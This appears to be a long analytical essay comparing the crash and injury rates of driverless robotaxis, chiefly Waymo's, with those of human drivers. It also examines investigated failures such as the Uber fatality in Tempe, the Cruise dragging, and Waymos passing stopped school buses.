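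Waymo applies an additional filter to serious-injury crashes. It requests the police report only if its own report to NHTSA lists the worst injury as serious or fatal, then counts the crash if the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. If Waymo listed the worst injury as moderate but the police considered it incapacitating, Waymo's count would omit the crash, while the human count would include a crash like it. Waymo also leaves out crashes until it receives the police report, so the newest months may be incomplete. But its reduction in serious-injury crashes would fall from 95 to 80 percent only if it had missed nine such crashes.

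### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. It then makes two adjustments that raise the human rate considerably.

The first is for location. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, where driverless taxis do much of their driving. Waymo divides the map into small areas and weights the human rate in each by the share of its own miles driven there:

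benchmark = Σ *wᵢ* × *rᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the share of Waymo's miles in area *i* and *rᵢ* is the human crash rate there. Suppose human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do 20 percent of their driving downtown, their average is 3.2. If Waymo does 70 percent of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 6.2.

Waymo also adjusts for unreported crashes. By a federal estimate, 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human drivers' police-reported injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. It does not correct the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

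The resulting benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, more than twice the adjusted national rate of 1.76 on city streets. Waymo argues that a national average is the wrong comparison for cars that drive mostly in dense cities, and that seems right. But using this benchmark means trusting the weighting, so an unweighted comparison is also useful.

### An outside check

The best study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they merged duplicates. They then removed incidents that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate arm hitting a car, along with those that happened off public roads or with a human driving, and two that had no description.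 That left 736 crashes across all companies.

To leave out minor scrapes, the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577, and counted every maybe as a yes.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles off the freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent range of 60 to 75 percent.

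That result depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the crashes. They labeled 25 of the 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars "yes," 39 "maybe" and 308 "no." Counting only the 25 would make the reduction 88 percent, while counting all 372 would put Waymo's rate 83 percent above the human one. Waymo would be no better than human drivers only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308, which is hard to believe.

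The federal data also provide a check on the sorting. Police had some involvement in 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybes" and 16 percent of the rest. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that they counted too many crashes as reportable. But if those percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, police had some involvement in about 83 of them. Using 83 instead of 64 would make the reduction 59 percent. That is probably too low, because police may also attend a driverless car's scrape that they would ignore between two human drivers.

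The city results vary more. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 4 percent higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers over the same distance. Two crashes are compatible with a rate anywhere from 87 percent lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

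San Francisco's 35 percent is uncertain too, with a range of about 4 to 58 percent. The human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the denser city. The official estimate of human mileage there rose by 29 percent in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be a data error. If it is, the human crash rate was higher than they calculated, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers was larger.

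Waymo's method has been peer reviewed, most recently in a 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles. The IIHS preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. The two studies should not count as separate samples, because Teoh and colleagues took Waymo's mileage from the 2025 study and both used crashes that Waymo reported. Teoh and Kidd also worked with Waymo's researchers to write a checklist of good practice for such studies. The preprint independently assesses mostly the same driving, so it is a good test of Waymo's benchmark but not of Waymo's mileage.

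For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS uses 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 of this difference, and the remaining factor of 3.6 presumably comes mostly from the choice of streets. The next table compares Waymo's 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles with different benchmarks.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
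|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo's, without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Waymo's, cut by a third to represent a sober, attentive driver | 2.51 | 73% |
| IIHS urban areas, with the correction | 2.19 | 69% |
| National city streets, 2022, with the correction | 1.76 | 62% |
| IIHS urban areas, without the correction | 1.49 | 55% |

The third row uses Goodall's estimate for police-reported crashes, which may not apply exactly to injuries. The last row is too harsh on Waymo, because it counts every minor injury alleged after a Waymo crash but only those injuries from human drivers' crashes that reached police records. Waymo's injury rate is lower than the human rate in every row, ranging from about half of it to less than a fifth.

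### Who hit whom

All these rates ignore fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 12 more, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12 a vehicle or bicycle ran into a moving one. In two crashes, nothing touched the Waymo. The article considered fault mixed or unclear in the other four, including one in which a Waymo hit a child near a school. An earlier review of 45 serious crashes, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, found that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a wheel came off.

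Both reviews rely on descriptions written by Waymo, and a car that is not legally at fault can still help cause a crash by braking unexpectedly. If Waymos did this often, other drivers would rear-end them more often than they rear-end each other. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were rear-ended at a rate 40 percent below that of human drivers. That difference is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Waymos are rear-ended more often. Waymo's rate of rear-ending another vehicle was 91 percent lower than the human rate, based on only two crashes.

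The comparison largely leaves out mistakes by a driverless car that lead other vehicles to crash without touching it. In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a lane of the US 101 freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo had to report this crash, but its safety comparison excludes it because nothing touched the Waymo.

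Excluding crashes in which the Waymo was not touched is reasonable, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that were not hit. But the comparison is fair only if human drivers cause such crashes about as often as Waymos do. Understanding AI found that when Waymos made mistakes, they had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long, which can make other vehicles collide. The effect on the total is probably small so far, since only two of the 78 crashes involved an untouched Waymo.

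### Deaths

News reports describe three fatal crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | San Francisco | A collision of several vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, killed one person |
| September 2025 | Tempe, Arizona | A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car struck the rider and drove away |
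| August 2026 | Dallas | A crash that included a Waymo and other vehicles killed a pedestrian |

A fourth is possible. A speeding car hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection in Phoenix on November 16, 2026, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. One person, reportedly the driver of the speeding car, had life-threatening injuries.

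Two of the fatal crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS urban areas had 0.022 vehicles in fatal crashes per million miles on non-freeway roads, or about six over that distance. Two is two-thirds fewer than six, but a count that small is compatible with anything from 96 percent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 20 percent more. These miles are enough to establish a large reduction in serious injuries but not any reduction in deaths, because human drivers have about ten times as many serious-injury crashes as fatal ones on the streets where Waymo operates.

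Waymo acknowledges this and doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported a rougher calculation by Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo had been in two fatal crashes over 127 million miles, or one per 64 million miles. Raifman compared this with about 80 million miles per death for American drivers and concluded that Waymo's death rate was higher.

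Waymo's figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes, not deaths. The matching human figure for 2024 was one vehicle per 59 million miles, slightly worse than Waymo's record. By June 2026 Waymo's figure had improved to one per 136 million miles because its fleet had driven farther without another fatal crash. The figure doubled in nine months for that reason, so it is too unstable to support either side.

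Zipper's own, stronger objection is that Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, so the result reveals little about deaths alone. Waymo answers that leaving deaths out would be worse, since a car that killed people but seldom injured them would look safe. That justifies including deaths, but not omitting a separate count of them. If both fatal crashes are among Waymo's three serious ones, as its definition implies, two-thirds of its serious crashes killed someone, compared with about one in six for human drivers on city streets nationally. Three crashes are far too few to show that Waymo's serious crashes are deadlier than human drivers', and nobody has blamed the Waymo in either fatal one, but the combined figure conceals the difference between these shares.

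Koopman, a safety engineer, estimates that clear comparisons with human drivers will take around 2 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in a little over eight years, or sooner with a larger fleet.

### Empty cars, easy roads and remote helpers

Koopman points out that Waymo's cars drive about half their miles in California without a passenger, when there is no occupant to injure. He expects robotaxis to do a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, simply because they carry a third as many people on average.

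Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in airbag crashes is 82 percent, the same as its reduction in injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the benefit. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 reportable Waymo crashes involved an empty Waymo. Six of those caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with people aboard. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. Raising Waymo's latest injury count by the same proportion would lower its reduction from 82 to about 75 percent, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of empty seats.

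Empty miles also matter if the aim is to make trips safer, because a robotaxi has to drive to its passenger first, while someone who drives to work covers only the miles of the trip. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, counting all its injury crashes against only the miles with a passenger aboard doubles the published rate, and the reduction compared with human drivers is about 64 percent instead of 82.

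Zipper's larger worry is that pleasant robotaxis will increase driving overall. Waymo replies that its cars would have to increase total driving by over 80 percent to cause a net rise in crashes. That figure understates Waymo's case, because at 18 percent of the human injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five and a half miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose. But when passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, every robotaxi crash is an additional one.

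Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, objects that Waymo has driven mostly on urban streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Any driver should have fewer severe crashes on slow streets. The benchmark excludes freeways but includes faster city roads. In the IIHS data, 48 percent of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the limit was 25 or lower, compared with 8 percent of human crashes, so Waymo probably drives more on slow streets. Weighting by area can't fully correct for this, because slow and fast streets can be close together.

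Another difference may make Waymo look worse than it is. About 41 percent of its reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers. If Waymo drives more at night, when human crash rates are higher, the human benchmark is too low, because the mileage data don't distinguish between day and night. Neither record includes much driving in snow, so the results provide almost no evidence about winter driving in Minneapolis.

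Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, argues that safety claims should include information about the people who help the cars remotely. Waymo points to an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, which found that its remote assistance followed industry practice. The combined record of cars and helpers is the right one for a passenger choosing a ride today, but it would be a poor guide to a future fleet with far fewer helpers per car. Waymo's crash data don't show how often its cars needed help to avoid a collision.

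Liu also told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and that outsiders lack the raw data. The IIHS preprint, published six months later, partly addresses the first complaint. Waymo addresses the second by publishing one file of crashes and another of its mileage by area. Researchers can check the crashes against federal reports and, for serious cases, police records, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures. Those figures would have to be very wrong to change the result, because 183 injury crashes would match Waymo's human benchmark only if the fleet had driven 49 million miles instead of 271 million.

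In late 2026, Raifman told the Los Angeles Times that autonomous vehicles are "likely quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions" in the places where companies allow them to operate. This is compatible with his doubts about deaths. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, similarly called the cars safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

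### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Waymo's safety record does not automatically apply to other companies' cars. Comparing another fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers requires a complete crash count, the miles the fleet drove without a human supervisor, and a human benchmark for the same streets. Federal reports provide only the crash count for the other American fleets.

Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes for the driverless cars of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which closed in 2024. They did not have Cruise's mileage, so they did not calculate a crash rate. Cruise would have had to drive about 10 million driverless miles to match the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, and 32 million to match Waymo's rate. The researchers could still compare the kinds of crash, and side impacts at right angles made up 29 percent of Cruise's crashes and 17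 percent of Waymo's. Cruise's larger share could simply mean that it had fewer crashes of other kinds.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, including those with a test driver aboard. The Los Angeles Times reported 18 Zoox crashes of any severity in California so far in 2026. That is a rate of 18 crashes per million miles if Zoox drove 1 million miles there, or 3.6 if it drove 5 million.

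Supervised miles can't substitute for driverless miles, because a test driver prevents some crashes that the software would have had. A supervised record therefore reflects the software and the person together. Mixing the two would distort even Waymo's figures. Waymo had 89 reportable crashes in the IIHS data, 25 of them with a human supervising, and it does not publish its supervised mileage. Dividing all 89 crashes by the 50 million driverless miles would give 1.78 per million miles, 39 percent above the driverless rate of 1.28.

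Tesla's customers drive enormous distances, but only with driver assistance, and its first robotaxi rides in Austin in 2025 had an employee in the car. Understanding AI found two Tesla robotaxi crashes with injuries in July 2025 and none reported from August to the following March. Whether that is a good record depends on how far the robotaxis drove. Human drivers in Austin have 1.42 injury crashes per million miles by the IIHS count and 3.25 by Waymo's. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower, Tesla would need about 0.9 million to 2.1 million driverless miles without an injury crash, depending on which human rate is used. Tesla also redacts most of the detail in its crash reports, so outsiders can't sort its crashes by severity or cause as they did Waymo's.

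The Standing General Order covers only American roads, so it provides no crash counts for driving in China by fleets such as Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. Even with full crash counts and mileage, comparing those fleets with an American benchmark would be misleading, because Chinese cities have different traffic and their police may record crashes differently. A fair comparison would need crash rates for human drivers on the same Chinese streets, with the same definition of a crash for both groups.

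## Investigations of single failures

Investigators try to explain individual crashes, which can't be done from a crash rate alone. They also examine dangerous driving that the rate leaves out because it ended without contact. In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause of an accident and can recommend changes but not order them. NHTSA can investigate a safety defect and press a company to recall its vehicles. For a driverless fleet, a recall is usually a software update that the company sends to its own cars, sometimes weeks before it files the paperwork.

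The table sorts seven cases by what went wrong.

| Mechanism | Case | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Uber test car kills a pedestrian, Tempe, March 2018 | Redesigned software avoided the crash in simulation; road tests resumed only at low speed |
| Wrong behavior after a first event | Cruise car drags a woman, San Francisco, October 2023 | Recall of 950 cars; the company closed before the fix had much of a trial |
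| Rule misapplied | Waymos pass stopped school buses, from September 2025 | Update in November 2025; most known incidents came after it |
| Rule misapplied | Waymos enter closed freeway lanes, from April 2026 | Freeway pause in May and recall in June; cars entered another closure in the fall |
| Disputed, possibly too much speed | Waymo hits a child, Santa Monica, January 2026 | Federal investigations still open in November 2026 |
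| Stopping in a dangerous place | Waymo stops on US 101, October 2025 | Another Waymo blocked a freeway ramp in Miami the following March |
| Loss of a shared service | Waymos stall in a power cut, San Francisco, December 2025 | Waymo shut the service down until it could clear the cars |

### Misperception: Uber in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, which was enough time to stop. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's logs to reconstruct how the software interpreted her.

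| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
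| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

Uber's software never labeled her a pedestrian. It should have braked for anything moving steadily toward the car's lane, as she was, whatever the label. But each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It also was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

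When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before responding. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the employee time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and it hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

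Uber limited how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, so it needed about 40 meters to stop, the distance it covered in two seconds at its speed before braking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to avoid the pedestrian. But by a rough calculation, full braking from that moment, with the quicker build-up that Uber later allowed, would have reduced the speed at which the car hit her to about 23 miles an hour.

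The employee had been looking down toward her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one, so its protection against a software error depended on one person's attention. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of this employee at work.

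Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, to account for jaywalking and to brake without the pause. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognized the woman 4.5 seconds before the car would have hit her and stopped the car in time. This is weak evidence that the fix would work elsewhere, because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent. When NTSB published its report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles an hour, so those tests could not show whether the fix worked at 45 miles an hour.

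The earlier record gave little warning. Uber's cars had driven the 11-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles. They had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle hit the Uber. None of the 37 involved an Uber hitting a pedestrian.

### Wrong behavior after a first event: Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, a woman entered a San Francisco crosswalk against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

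Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. According to the recall filing that NHTSA published, the car would often pull out of traffic and otherwise stay where it was. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, since a stopped car can cause a second crash. But Cruise later explained that the woman was low on the ground and that the software mistook the frontal impact for a side impact. The software therefore responded as it would to a side impact, by pulling over.

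Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars that November, according to NHTSA. Cruise had little chance to test the fix in driverless service, because California had suspended its driverless permit two weeks earlier and the company closed in 2024.

A car can also make the opposite mistake and stay still when it should move. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot at four miles an hour. It stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a collision because of the Cruise case, though this is a guess. The two cases show that neither "always stay" nor "always pull over" is a safe rule, because the car has to detect whether someone is under it.

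Cruise's handling of the facts damaged the company as much as the crash did. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the report with a California regulator. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging. Staff then briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) without mentioning the dragging. They planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself," but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly.

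Reporters saw a shorter video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. The company's press staff drafted a statement shortly after midnight, before they knew about the dragging, saying that the car stopped immediately after impact. Executives were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision, and the company did not correct its own account after it learned of the dragging. The DMV complained that it had to learn of the dragging from another agency.

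Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that employees meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The finding on intent deserves caution because the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors, interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but no regulators, and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened their own investigations by the time Fortune (2024) covered the report.

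Nearly all comparisons of driverless fleets with human drivers depend on crash reports written by companies. If the report of this crash left out the dragging, the crash would still count as one injury crash, but it would look as if another driver had thrown a pedestrian under a blameless car, and readers would not know that the software had a dangerous fault.

### A rule misapplied: Waymo and school buses

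American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, drove across the front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and continued past its stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the agency learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation in October.

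Waymo traced a series of such incidents to an interaction between two parts of its software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that it had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the road. The rule about not holding up buses had not caused this behavior before the update.

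All 3,067 of Waymo's driverless cars had the software fault that led them to pass stopped school buses. Waymo sent out a correction between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions, but WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes a letter from Austin's school district about a Waymo that drove past a bus "while the student was still in the road." Texas authorities asked the company to suspend service in school districts. Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

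NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12, two months after the update. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

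This incident had a different cause from the one Waymo had corrected. The car stopped, apparently could not interpret the scene, and received a wrong answer from a person, rather than deciding that it was blocking the bus. The November update may have worked as intended and still left another way for the same result to occur. NHTSA had raised this possibility in December, when it asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain the role of remote assistance in deciding whether a car may pass a bus.

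Talk1370 reported that another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on March 25 while children were boarding, and that NTSB added the incident to its investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

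The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause. Koopman predicted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months. By then, at Waymo's pace of releases, the software under investigation will be several versions old.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with road works followed a similar course. In April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a sign marking a freeway ramp as closed. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that Waymos entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported that the company paused its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June.

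The Arizona Daily Star checked NHTSA's data and found no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction. This does not necessarily contradict the account of the ramp, because companies have to report crashes, and driving into a closed lane without hitting anything is not a crash. A fleet's cars could do this every day without affecting its crash rate until one of them hit a road crew.

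The cars were back on freeways by the fall, and three of them entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways starting November 11, according to HeadTopics' *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall for closed lanes. It was still working on the remedy on November 20, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries.

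A second recall filed the same day did follow a collision. A Waymo had been following a police officer's hand signals at an intersection when something blocked its view of the officer. The published account is brief, but the car may have lost the instruction when it could no longer see the officer, much as Uber's software lost a pedestrian's tracking history when it reclassified her. Waymo had finished updating its cars to fix this fault two weeks before it filed the recall.

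Keeping cars off freeways shrinks the operating domain rather than changing the software. This takes effect immediately and doesn't require understanding the cause of the failure, but it works only while the restriction is in place. Waymo also took this approach after an empty car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in April. It removed roads with a high flood risk from its service while it worked on a correction.

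### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran across a street in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) places the collision within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

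Waymo says that its car braked from 17 miles an hour to 6 before impact and that a human driver would have hit the child harder. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), the company said the lower impact speed demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit."

The physics of braking allows a rough check of the claim. If the car braked at a constant 8 meters per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it would travel 3.2 meters while slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour. The table gives the impact speed for other drivers who start braking at the same spot or slightly past it.

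| Speed before braking | Delay after the spot where the Waymo braked | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | None | 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.1 seconds | 10 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.2 seconds | 13 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.5 seconds | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | None | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | 0.2 seconds | 9 mph |
| 12 mph | 0.2 seconds | Stops in time |

Waymo's claim is easy to believe if we assume a human driver would have started at the same speed. A driver who braked a fifth of a second later would have hit the child at about twice the speed, and few people react as quickly as a computer that continuously monitors the road.

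But a careful driver might not have been going 17 miles an hour. The limit was 25, but Understanding AI notes that the collision happened 40 feet from a school zone with a limit of 15. A car going 15 that braked at the same spot would have stopped before reaching the child. This doesn't depend on the assumed braking force, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and 15² is less than 17² − 6². A driver going 12 miles an hour could have reacted more slowly and still stopped in time.

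In Waymo's study of fatal crashes in Chandler, the modeled attentive driver starts at the speed the Waymo was already going. If the company used the same method here, its comparison covers reactions but not the decision to slow down beforehand. That decision is part of what NHTSA is investigating, which is whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time. Many human drivers would also have passed the SUV at 17 mph or faster, so the car could turn out to be better than an average driver but worse than a careful one.

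After the impact, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. Unlike the Cruise car, this one did not pull over on its own.

### Stopping in a dangerous place

A Level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop when it can't continue. On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo up an entrance ramp onto the US 101 freeway, although Waymo had not yet approved that car for freeways. Unable to continue, the car followed this principle but stopped in a dangerous place, the right lane about 30 meters past the ramp, where there was no shoulder.

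Four vehicles drove around the stopped Waymo car. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck, which then fell from the road. Two people in the truck complained of back pain but declined to go to a hospital. The first cause was a route-planning mistake, and the car's cameras and brakes may have worked perfectly. Driving slowly to the next exit would probably have been safer than stopping, but Waymo had not approved its software for that road.

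In March 2026 a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its service area because of construction and braked abruptly across a freeway ramp, according to a passenger quoted by Understanding AI. It stayed there for 45 minutes until a tow truck came, while several cars swerved around it. Nobody crashed, although the stop lasted about 20 times as long as the one on US 101.

### Loss of a shared service: the San Francisco power cut

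In December 2025 a power cut shut off traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymos stalled in the streets. No car was broken, but the failures were correlated because all the cars relied on the same signals. Actuarial Review, a magazine for insurance statisticians, attributes the gridlock to unfamiliar conditions that overloaded the software, including more pedestrians in the road and other stuck robotaxis nearby. If so, this was worse than a shared cause alone, because each stalled car made the next more likely to stall.

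HeadTopics reports that Waymo shut the service down, that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand, and that an emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. HeadTopics is an aggregator, so these figures may not be exact. In the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars that each stall one day in 10,000, 63 stalls would take about 210 days to occur. A city could cope with that many over seven months, but these happened on one evening and blocked streets that emergency crews needed.

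Shutting down is a reasonable emergency measure, but it does not move cars that have already stopped in traffic. A lasting fix would have to let those cars get out of the way when signals are not working, without all of them needing help at once.

### Why cases cannot give a rate

Cases reach investigators because someone was badly hurt, a camera was running or a journalist took an interest. By January 2026 Austin's school district had counted about two dozen incidents involving Waymos and school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), while Atlanta's public schools recorded six. Austin's higher count may reflect cameras on its buses rather than worse driving by Waymos there. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record passing vehicles, and a district with such cameras will find more violations.

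Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of encounters. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The company's public answer, quoted by Education Week, was that its cars safely handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, the 12 citations in the seven weeks before mid-November come to one for every 1,750 encounters, or 99.94 percent reliability. The true figure could be much lower, since police do not see every violation. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, is confident that the cars are safer than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal. On January 12, five human drivers passed the bus, as did one Waymo. But nobody counted the drivers who stop for buses, so the incident can't be used to calculate a human failure rate for comparison.

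A fleet's injury rate can look normal even when its cars have a serious fault. The woman whom the Cruise car dragged was the first pedestrian injured in a crash with one of the company's cars in over 5 million miles, some of them with a human supervising. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have injured one or two pedestrians over that distance.

A single repeat of a failure can prove that a fix was incomplete, even without a mileage figure. When a Waymo passed a bus on January 12, it disproved the company's belief that its November update had fixed the problem. Proving that a later fix works is harder, but the zero-failure formula can help. At the earlier rate of 12 citations in seven weeks, the chance of going two school weeks without one is about 3 percent. Waymo claims there were none from March to early November, which is many more than two school weeks even excluding the summer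 break. If police and schools kept watching as closely as before, the violations have become much rarer, though the claim cannot prove that they have stopped.

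## Insurance: claims records and cover for rare, very large losses

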